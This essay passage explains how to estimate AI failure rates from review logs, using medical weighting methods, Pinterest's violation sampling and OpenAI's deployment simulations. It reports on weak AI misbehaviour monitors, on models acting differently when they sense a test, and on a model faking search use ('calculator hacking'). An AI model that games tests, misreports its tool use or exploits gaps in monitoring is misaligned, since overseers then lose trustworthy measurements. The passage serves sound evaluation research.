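*Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* advises against using today's joint count for patients who visit today and the last recorded count for everyone else, because joint counts can change dramatically between visits.

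Smith, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* that current outcomes may affect visit times even when past outcomes barely predict them. In the asthma trial they analysed, the last recorded score barely predicted the timing of the next assessment, but the score on the day could still have affected it. Similarly, a log in which past failures barely predict reviews may consist largely of reviews that a current failure triggered.

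### Active joints and biologic drugs

*Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* applies sensitivity analysis to data from 414 people with psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease linked to psoriasis. The researchers matched patients who were starting a biologic drug with randomly chosen patients who had never taken one, and compared the two groups' counts of active (inflamed) joints. Patients averaged nine to ten visits, about seven months apart. About half of the counts were zero, and the highest was 59.

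The study multiplies the usual intensity by a factor that depends on Y, the current number of active joints:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(γ′Z(t)) × exp(φ log(Y(t) + 1))

The last factor equals (Y + 1) to the power φ, where Y is the current number of active joints. If φ is 0, the current count has no effect. Compared with a patient who has the same history but no active joints, a patient with three is twice as likely to visit if φ is 0.5 and four times as likely if φ is 1. With 59 active joints, the factor is about 8 if φ is 0.5 and 60 if φ is 1.

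Once the analyst has chosen φ, the weights require Y only at visits, where it is known. To estimate γ, the researchers weighted each visit by 1/(Y + 1)^φ, which cancels the assumed effect of the current outcome on the visit rate. They did this for φ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows their results converted to ratios, so 0.70 means 30% fewer active joints with biologics.

| Time since the start | No weights | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
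|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Year 2 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Year 3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Year 4 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Year 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Later | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Ordinary inverse intensity weighting (φ = 0) changed the estimates little, and the assumed value of φ mattered much more. With φ = 1, the first-year estimate went from 14% more active joints to 30% fewer. None of the differences was statistically significant with φ = 0, but those in years 1, 4 and 5 became barely significant with φ = 1.

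Applying the same φ to both groups lowers the estimated average more in the group whose joint counts vary more. If everyone in a group always had five active joints, visits could not over-represent bad times, and no value of φ would change the average.

The values 0, 0.5 and 1 for φ are not based on the data. The journal version of *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* adds a procedure that bases the range of φ on how much of the variation in visits the current outcome could explain beyond what the recorded history and time already explain.

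### Balancing weights

The researchers calculated the weights in two ways. Fitted weights use the coefficients γ from the Cox model. In a limited sample, visits weighted this way may still have a different mix of histories from the patients under follow-up. Balancing weights have the same form, but the researchers choose the coefficients to make the two mixes match over time. If accounts with a recent complaint made up 5% of use in a deployment log, balancing weights would give reviews of those accounts 5% of the total weight.

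In the arthritis data, the choice between fitted and balancing weights made almost no difference. With φ = 0, the largest fitted weight was 4.56 and the largest balancing weight was 3.51, but the medians were the same and the standard errors differed by at most 0.01. Visits depended only weakly on the recorded history, so none of the weights were extreme.

In simulations, balancing weights did much better than fitted weights, with consistently less bias and smaller errors. In the harder scenario, recorded traits made some patients roughly 1,000 times as likely to visit as others, a spread similar to the invented log's. Fitted weights then gave larger errors than no weights in estimates of how the outcome changed over time, even with the correct model and the true φ. Balancing weights are therefore a promising alternative to trimming, which limits large weights by giving up some of the balance.

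They would not help in the invented log, however. Dividing each group's hours by its reviews already balances the three groups exactly, and that balance requires giving quiet reviews a weight of 1,000.

Balancing also corrects only for recorded history. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* (Kalia, Saarela and colleagues, 2023) uses similar weights for diabetes records, but assumes that the current outcome does not affect visits once the history is known. In the arthritis study, only the assumed φ accounts for the current outcome's effect on visits.

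### Tilting the distribution of unseen outcomes

Smith and colleagues make their assumption about the outcomes instead of the visits. They assume that, among people with the same history, the distribution of the outcome Y at unobserved moments is the distribution at observed moments multiplied by exp(αY) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting, and α is the sensitivity parameter.

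A negative α means that unseen outcomes tend to be lower than seen ones, as happens when high values trigger observation. With α = −0.2, a person whose outcome is one unit higher is about 22% more likely to have an assessment at that moment.

The asthma trial had 301 low-income participants. All received training in an online portal for contacting their doctors, and one group also had home visits from community health workers. The outcome was a score from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning worse asthma. Many assessments were late. Some participants may have ignored requests because they felt well, while others were too ill to respond, so α could be positive or negative.

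To limit the range of α, Smith and colleagues asked a clinician which average scores would be implausible. The clinician said 3.0 or higher and 1.2 or lower, which ruled out α above 0.49 in the home-visit group and above 0.20 in the other.

With α = 0 in both groups, home visits lowered the average score at six months by an estimated 0.39, but the 95% interval included zero. With α = −0.2 in the home-visit group only, the estimated reduction was 0.63 and the interval excluded zero. When α was the same in both groups, there was no strong evidence of an effect. Similarly, a new model version could look worse than it is if its report button is more prominent.

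*SensIAT* (Redd, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this analysis. The software fits the models of visits and observed outcomes once and reuses them for every α. It assumes that nobody drops out, so it does not account for users who leave.

The original method was for continuous outcomes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to yes-or-no outcomes, which a failure rate requires. In the paper's simulations, neither outcome was more than about 3.3 times as likely as the other to lead to an assessment. Even so, wrongly assuming α = 0 biased the estimated difference between groups by up to 38 percentage points. The bias was at most 2 points when α was the same in both groups, presumably because the groups had similar outcomes.

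### What recommended visit dates add

Garrett, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Why recommended visit intervals should be extracted when conducting longitudinal analyses*, narrow the problem by separating planned from unplanned visits. They studied 149 patients with juvenile dermatomyositis, who made 2,912 visits to a Toronto hospital. At most of these visits, the doctor recommended when to return, and the recommendations explained 78% of the variation in the actual intervals between visits.

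The recommended date for a visit is set at an earlier visit, so it cannot depend on the current flare. Garrett and colleagues therefore assume sequential ignorability for visits near the recommended date, which were 77% of the visits they could classify. They apply exponential tilting only to early and late visits.

The sensitivity parameter for early visits was based on a specialist's judgment. The specialist thought that a child who had not got worse would almost never come in within two weeks without an appointment, whereas a child who had got much worse would have a 60% to 99% chance of doing so. This gave a range of 4 to 7 for the parameter, which means a child who has got much worse is roughly 50 to 1,100 times as likely to come early as one who has not got worse.

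The main result was the area under the curve of average disease activity. It was 19.9 without weights, 19.2 with ordinary weighting, and 17.2 to 16.9 over the specialist's range. Allowing for flares that trigger early visits lowered the estimate by a further 2.0 to 2.3, about three times the 0.7 reduction from ordinary weighting. Neither the exact value within the range nor the parameter for late visits had much effect.

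A deployment log can provide the same kind of information if it records why each review happened. Suppose user reports cause all the extra reviews of failing quiet hours in the invented log. If the log labels those reviews, the analyst can exclude them and use the roughly 980 routine ones. The estimate is then right on average again, though as unstable as before.

### A range of failure rates for the invented log

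Without such labels, the analyst has to assume how strongly failures trigger reviews. In the outcome-triggered version of the log, reviewers find 9.8 failures in about 990 reviews of quiet hours, so the weighted failure rate in the quiet group is q = 0.99%. Let k be how many times as likely reviewers are to look at a failing quiet hour as at any other quiet hour. Dividing the odds of failure among reviewed hours by k gives the true quiet failure rate:

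p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

The formula of Gao and colleagues gives the same result with α = −log k. The arthritis study needed an assumed curve, log(Y + 1), for how the trigger grows with the number of joints. A yes-or-no outcome needs no such curve, because a single ratio for each group describes any possible trigger.

The other two groups contribute 490 failing hours, which gives these overall rates:

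| k | Quiet failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trigger) | 0.99% | 1.02% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.147% |
| 50 (the true value) | 0.020% | 0.069% |
| 100 | 0.010% | 0.059% |

Most of the change comes at low values of k. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the estimate by 86%, while raising it from 10 to 100 lowers the estimate by only another 0.09 percentage points. As with the early visits in Toronto, knowing that the trigger is strong matters more than knowing exactly how strong it is.

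The table assumes that failures trigger extra reviews only in the quiet group. If the warned group also had a k of 10, it would have about 19 failing hours instead of 190, and every overall rate in the table would be about 0.017 percentage points lower.

Asking experts for a plausible failure rate, as Smith and colleagues did with asthma scores, would be circular here. Assuming that k is between 10 and 100 is the same as assuming that the quiet failure rate is between 0.01% and 0.1%, which is what the developer wants to find out. The developer would do better to base k on how the monitor works. If the monitor flags 5% of failing hours and 0.1% of other hours in tests, k is 50. But staged failures may be easier to detect than real ones.

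### Estimating k with a random audit

The analyst can estimate p directly from a random audit of quiet hours, then calculate k by dividing the odds of failure among the reviews in the log by the odds in the audit.

Failures in quiet hours are so rare that a small audit can only put an upper limit on their rate. If an audit of 1,000 hours finds none, the quiet failure rate is probably below 0.3%, so k is at least about 3.3. This lowers the highest plausible overall rate from 1.02% to 0.34%. If an audit of 10,000 hours finds two failures, k could be from about 14 to 410, but the overall rate is between about 0.05% and 0.12%. With ten failures in 50,000 hours, the range for k is about 27 to 104. All these ranges ignore sampling error in the log's counts, which would widen them.

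The audit gives the failure rate for the period it covers without k, so the reason to estimate k is to reuse it later. If the company knew that k was 50, the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate would be about 0.007 percentage points, compared with 0.044 in the original log, where failures did not trigger reviews. A monitor triggered by failures finds many more of them, which makes the estimate more precise once the analyst can correct for the trigger.

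However, k may change when the model changes. Suppose a new version fails five times as often as the old one in quiet hours, but its failures are subtler and k drops from 50 to 10. Reviewers would still find about 9.8 failures in 990 quiet reviews. An analyst who kept using 50 would report 0.069% when the true rate was 0.147%. The company would have to repeat the audit after each important change to the model, the monitor or the way users report problems.

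### Why a cap on the weights cannot replace k

With k = 50, the correct weight is 20 for a quiet review that finds a failure and 1,000 for one that does not. Ordinary weighting gives every quiet review the same weight, so a cap cannot separate the two. In the normalised estimate, a cap that lowers this weight reduces the quiet group's influence but leaves its estimated failure rate at 0.99%.

In the known-total estimate, where successes add nothing to the numerator, a cap of 10 or more has the same effect as assuming k is about 1,000 divided by the cap. Choosing a cap therefore amounts to choosing k without evidence about what triggers reviews. The usual 95th-percentile cap, which changes nothing in this log, is equivalent to assuming k is 1.

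## Pinterest's daily measurement: weights known by design

A developer who selects items for review at random, setting and recording each item's chance of selection, doesn't have to guess how strongly failures trigger reviews. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures policy violations this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year.

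Pinterest's system estimates the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, which is a failure rate per view. User reports would be a poor substitute because many harms go unreported and some viewers were looking for the content. Across policies, the estimated share correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

### From a risk score to an estimate

Pinterest's safety models already give each item a risk score s. If an item had V views that day, its chance p of entering the sample is proportional to

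V × (s^g + ε)

The exponent g sets how much the score matters, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the chance of selection above zero. With g = 0, selection depends only on views. With g = 1, an item with a score of 0.8 is 80 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.01. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so new content can also enter.

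A language model then labels each sampled item as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), using a written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label. Each label gets the weight w = V/p, and the estimate is

R = Σ wY / Σ w

This is the normalised estimate again. The views cancel, so w is proportional to 1/(s^g + ε). With g = 1, the item with a score of 0.8 counts one eightieth as much as the item with a score of 0.01, which offsets its greater chance of selection.

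The variance formula simplifies to approximately

Σ w²(Y − R)² / (Σ w)²

and the 95% interval is R plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. When violations are rare, R is close to zero. A violating item then adds almost its full squared weight to the numerator, while a benign item adds very little unless its weight is enormous.

Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other evidence. Dobi and colleagues report that using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. As their simulation shows, a higher share of violations in the sample doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate.

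### A poor score costs precision

The simulation has 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which violate the policy. Risk scores average 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for benign ones. Violations account for 0.482% of views. Dobi and colleagues drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of g. In the table, the violating share for g = 2 and the effective sample size for g = 0 are calculated from the simulation's formulas.

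| Exponent g | Violating share of sample | Interval width (g = 1 is 1.0) | Effective sample size / sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.01 |

Using the score with g = 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, a reduction that would otherwise require more than three times as many labels. The effective sample size also fell by more than half, so it was again a misleading guide to the precision of a failure rate.

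With g = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, yet the interval was wider than with no score. Judging by the simulation's formulas, benign items seem to have caused this. A benign item with a score near zero rarely enters the sample, but when it does, its large weight adds a lot to the denominator. Most samples contain too few such items, so the denominator is usually too small and the estimate too high. This fits the average error of +7.5% that Dobi and colleagues found for g = 4. Pinterest knows the day's total views from its logs, and dividing by that total would avoid the problem. By the same formulas, the interval for g = 4 would then be roughly half as wide as the one for g = 1.

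Dobi and colleagues also made the risk score worse at separating violating items from benign ones, as might happen when a model goes out of date. In the severe case, the interval widened by 63%, but the average error stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. The interval was still slightly narrower than it was with no score.

Pinterest sets the sampling probabilities itself, so its weights are right even if the score is useless, whereas in inverse intensity weighting a wrong intensity model gives wrong weights. Sequential ignorability also holds by design in Pinterest's sample. Violating items enter the sample more often, but only because of their scores and views, which p already takes into account.

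Positivity can still fail, because a lottery can't reach conversations that the company may not read.

### A violating item with a low score

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong on a given day. In the simulation with g = 1, the weights 1/s in a sample of 10,000 add up to about 49,000. A violating item with a score of 0.001, the equivalent of a quiet failure in the invented log, has a weight of 1,000. Drawing it would raise the estimate by about 2 percentage points, four times the true rate.

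The simulation hardly tests this case. Under its formulas, only about one violating item in 6,000 scores below 0.2, and the population has about 1,500 violating items. Real risk models may well give low scores to new kinds of violation. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), which develops a similar sampling method, warns that the variance can become very large when a model is wrong about an item but its estimated uncertainty is near zero.

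Pinterest looks for days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate. When widely viewed violations recur in consecutive samples, experts check whether they reflect an ambiguous policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake. Unlike capping the weights, this review can reveal what the risk score is missing.

### Reserving part of the sample for random draws

A developer can also limit the weights before drawing the sample. Suppose a share e of the reviews is chosen uniformly at random and the rest by risk. If u is an item's chance of review under fully uniform sampling and r its chance under fully risk-based sampling, its overall chance is

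e × u + (1 − e) × r

This is at least e × u, so no weight can exceed 1/e times the uniform-sampling weight 1/u. With e = 0.5, the largest possible weight is twice the uniform one. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) calls this a defensive mixture and recommends it as good practice. Pinterest's ε is much weaker protection. In the simulation it is one millionth, which prevents a chance of zero but allows enormous weights. (For Pinterest, the counterpart of a uniform draw is one in proportion to views.)

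The invented log with scarce quiet reviews shows the benefit. Every row of the table has about 2,800 reviews in total, and only the number of random reviews changes. The known-total estimate is right on average in every row.

| Share drawn uniformly | Largest weight | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.140 |
| 10% | 2,704 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 690 | 0.037 |
| 85% | 418 | 0.031 |
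| 100% | 357 | 0.049 |

Making half of the reviews random cuts the standard deviation by almost three quarters. It also lowers the maximum weight to 690 by increasing the number of reviews of quiet hours from 98 to about 1,420. Capping the original log's weights at 690 adds no reviews, and it moves both estimates away from the true rate of 0.0686%. On average, the normalised estimate becomes 0.57%, about eight times the true rate, and the known-total estimate becomes 0.050%.

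However, when half of the reviews are random, reviewers find fewer failures, about 130 instead of 259, which matters if the company also wants examples to study. The random share also wastes some labels if the risk score is very good. The best share in this log is about 85%, but that depends on where the failures are.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimates the best share from data. It shows why this is needed with a survey on approval of a presidential candidate, which used a model trained on little data to choose whom to ask. Sampling by the model's uncertainty gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling, and mixing the two did better than either. Even with uncertainty sampling alone, the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should.

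Their method predicts how large the model's errors are for each kind of case, then picks the share that minimises the resulting variance. In large samples, the result is no worse than uniform or purely targeted sampling if the predicted errors are accurate, but rare failures are difficult to predict accurately. If past reviews found no quiet failures, a developer might predict no errors in quiet hours, and the method would then set the share of random reviews to zero. Li and colleagues add a safeguard that allows for a certain amount of error in the predictions, which moves the result towards uniform sampling.

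Without suitable past data, a fixed uniform share is simpler. *Active Statistical Inference* uses 50% by default when cases arrive one at a time. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best uniform share when sampling by uncertainty had a median of 75%.

Some of this literature uses "trimming" for the design remedy. For example, *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses it to mean mixing in uniform sampling.

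A company that has kept its conversations can still add random reviews later, as long as it calculates the weights from each conversation's combined chance of review. It has to resort to capping the weights only if the unreviewed conversations are gone or can't be accessed.

### When the labels are wrong

Correct sampling weights do not correct wrong labels. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of benign items that the labeller marks as violating, and let r now be its recall, the share of violating items that it catches. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is on average

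rθ + f(1 − θ)

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, more than the entire failure rate in the invented log. With that false-alarm rate and a recall of 90%, the log's measured rate would be 0.16% instead of 0.0686%. When failures are rare, missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do, because a recall of 90% lowers it by only a tenth.

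Large weights make the false alarms conspicuous. In the original invented log, a labeller with this false-alarm rate would wrongly mark about one of the 980 quiet reviews as a failure, and that mistake would count as 1,000 failing hours. A person could recheck every apparent quiet failure with little effort, since there would be only about one per log. A cap on the weights would hide real quiet failures as well as false alarms.

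The error may be larger if the labeller checks for several kinds of misbehaviour at once. *ASSERT* (2026) notes that with k independent criteria, the overall false-alarm rate is about k times the rate for one. Ten criteria, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would add about a percentage point.

If f and r are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (r − f). But f must be known very precisely. If people check 10,000 benign items and find ten false alarms, the standard error of f is about 0.03 percentage points, nearly half of the failure rate in the invented log. Dobi and colleagues therefore devote much of their checking to benign items. They also draw the checked items from the same lottery and weight them in the same way, because a labeller may make more mistakes on widely viewed or risky content.

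Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compare labellers on adult content that experts had already judged. A majority vote of three people had a false-alarm rate 2.8 percentage points lower than a single non-expert reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate was at least 2.8%. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had recall 22.5 points higher than the single reviewer's, but its false-alarm rate was 47.7 points higher. They deliberately included many difficult cases in the test set, so false-alarm rates for ordinary content are presumably much lower.

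### How often language-model monitors are wrong

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured both kinds of error in detecting AI misbehaviour. They built 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same request. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong answer and gaming a test. They asked 22 language models to judge the responses. The table shows results for four of the models under two prompts, one that asks only for a verdict and one that also asks for quoted evidence.

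| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Across all 22 models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The models are mostly cheap ones from 2025 or earlier. Half of the responses contain misbehaviour, much of which Yang and colleagues provoked with planted cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. The figures therefore don't estimate how current monitors would perform on ordinary traffic.

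If they did apply, the measured failure rate would barely reflect the true rate. With the verdict-only rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a true rate of 0.0686% would appear as 36.0%, and a tenfold increase would raise that only to 36.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not fix this, because an error of one percentage point in f would shift the corrected rate by more than one point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-alarm rate.

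Error rates measured on familiar failures may not apply to new ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. A monitor can also report no failures because it misses them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge for transaction agents had a recall of about 0.2. It flagged nothing on one data set, but with recall that low, this is almost no evidence about the true failure rate.

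A monitor too inaccurate to label failures can still help choose which conversations people review, because a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the monitor flags 85% of failures and 36% of other conversations, and people label the sample correctly, dividing the sample optimally between flagged and unflagged conversations takes about a quarter fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

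## OpenAI's samples of ChatGPT traffic: measuring without failure triggers

Pinterest samples risky content more often and corrects for this with weights. OpenAI uses a simpler design to predict how often a new model will misbehave, giving every eligible user message in ChatGPT the same chance of selection. The weights are therefore equal and none need trimming, so the estimated failure rate is the share of failures in the sample.

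Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this design on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

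OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, and the new model writes the next reply. GPT-5 grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, made-up facts and lies about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast failure rate. After the release, GPT-5 grades the new model's real replies using the same instructions.

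OpenAI picks each message before the new model has replied to it, so a failure cannot influence the choice, and sequential ignorability holds by design. The check after release also uses ordinary traffic instead of flags or complaints. The same graders are used both times, so a close match between the two results shows that the simulation is realistic, but not that the graders are right.

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This matters because models can behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model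 that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

### Prompts that had already produced failures

OpenAI also has a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used this failure-triggered record as a baseline. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts with its rates in real use, and the last column is the first rate divided by the second.

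| Category | Failures on selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor would convert the first column into the second. The ratio also changes from model to model. For hate, it was about 1,030 with GPT-5 but about 120 with GPT-5.2, so a developer who calibrated the prompts on one model would badly misestimate the failure rate of the next. Differences between graders may explain some of this.

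A developer might settle for knowing whether a failure rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the uniform sample with the selected prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The uniform sample predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the selected prompts in seven (54%). In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the selected prompts were correct in nine and the uniform sample in eight.

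The traffic samples' advantage in predicting the larger changes is less clear than the percentages suggest. Three of the selected prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures with any model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the traffic samples were right nine times and the selected prompts seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Nine of the 13 predictions were also retrospective, made for models whose real rates were already available.

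To turn results on the selected prompts into forecasts of actual rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(rate on selected prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from only three earlier models. For sexual content, α was negative, meaning that models that failed more often on the selected prompts failed less often in real use. The line therefore predicted that the rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 110.2. The uniform sample's forecast was 92.1.

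The uniform sample gave better forecasts in six of the nine categories. The average difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

These results show that unweighted failure-selected prompts are a poor guide to real failure rates. Nobody tried weighting the prompts, so the results don't show whether it would have helped. The fitted line adjusts each category's overall result, whereas weighting would adjust each prompt for its chance of entering the set.

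Suppose one message in 100 is risky. An old model fails on 3% of risky messages and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and the developer keeps every message that led to a failure. About three quarters of the kept messages are then risky. If a new model fails on 6% of risky messages and 0.01% of ordinary ones, its true failure rate is 0.07%, but it fails on 4.5% of the kept messages. Weighting each risky message by about 33 and each ordinary one by 10,000 corrects the estimate to 0.07% on average. Capping the weights at 33 makes them equal, which returns the estimate to 4.5%.

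To find those weights, the developer would need a random sample of messages to measure how often the old model failed on each kind, including ordinary ones. But the developer could run the new model directly on that sample, and would then need the selected prompts only to study risky messages more closely.

### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

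Across 60 pairs of model and category, the forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates, for example, ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Across its 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation with those rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, so assuming that nothing would change would have worked about as well.

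The main preregistered test of the method gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues had hypothesized that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates would. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The result had looked more promising (p = 0.20) before the researchers corrected some inputs, including a GPT-5.2 rate for made-up facts miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

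Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of these 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

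The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

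A random sample gives the right mix of conversations, but a model may still behave differently in a simulation than in real use. The measurement after release avoids this problem because it uses graded replies that users received. It is therefore the relevant measurement for estimating the failure rate of a model already in use.

### How many conversations a rare failure requires

The drawback of uniform sampling is that it spends nearly all its effort on conversations in which nothing went wrong. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

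1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.003%, that is about 100,000 conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure.

Finding one failure shows that the problem exists but gives little information about how common it is. The next table uses standard approximations to show what more ambitious goals would require at the same failure rate.

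| Goal | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one failure | 100,000 |
| 95% chance of at least ten failures | 520,000 |
| 80% chance of detecting that a new version fails twice as often | 780,000 per version |
| 95% interval within 20% of the estimate either way | 3.2 million |

Reading 100,000 conversations at two minutes each would take people about 3,300 hours, so samples of this size are practical only with automatic graders. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.003% of the conversations without failures would double the measured failure rate.

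Williams and colleagues used a similar calculation to work out what their search for new kinds of misbehaviour could rule out. They assumed that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds at least that common, the chance of missing one or more would be at most 5%. The search found none. There is little evidence that it detects everything that appears ten times, apart from a retrospective test in which it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

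OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require a sample of 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the resulting bias, as Pinterest does.

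### Conversations with no chance of selection

OpenAI's main study samples only eligible traffic. It leaves out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, employee traffic and conversations with file attachments. It also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All of these have a selection probability of zero, so positivity fails for them. Williams and colleagues say their estimates are most representative of the traffic that remains.

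Weighting alone cannot correct for traffic that the sample excludes. Suppose a sample drawn from 60% of a company's traffic has a failure rate of 0.04%. If the other 40% fails five times as often, the overall rate is 0.104%. Without any assumption about the missing traffic, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.024% to about 40%. A larger sample of the same 60% would barely narrow this range.

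The missing traffic probably differs from the sampled traffic. A coding agent can damage files or skip tests, which a model has little opportunity to do in an ordinary chat. Users may also choose temporary chats for subjects they don't want on record.

OpenAI has studied part of this traffic separately, using about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees worked with Codex. It sampled these uniformly from the sessions for which it had a full copy of the code, so the sample also leaves out some use. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent runs commands and contacts other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so another language model imitates the responses of the agent's tools.

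A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had no extra help. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but employees at an AI company may use a coding agent very differently from the company's customers.

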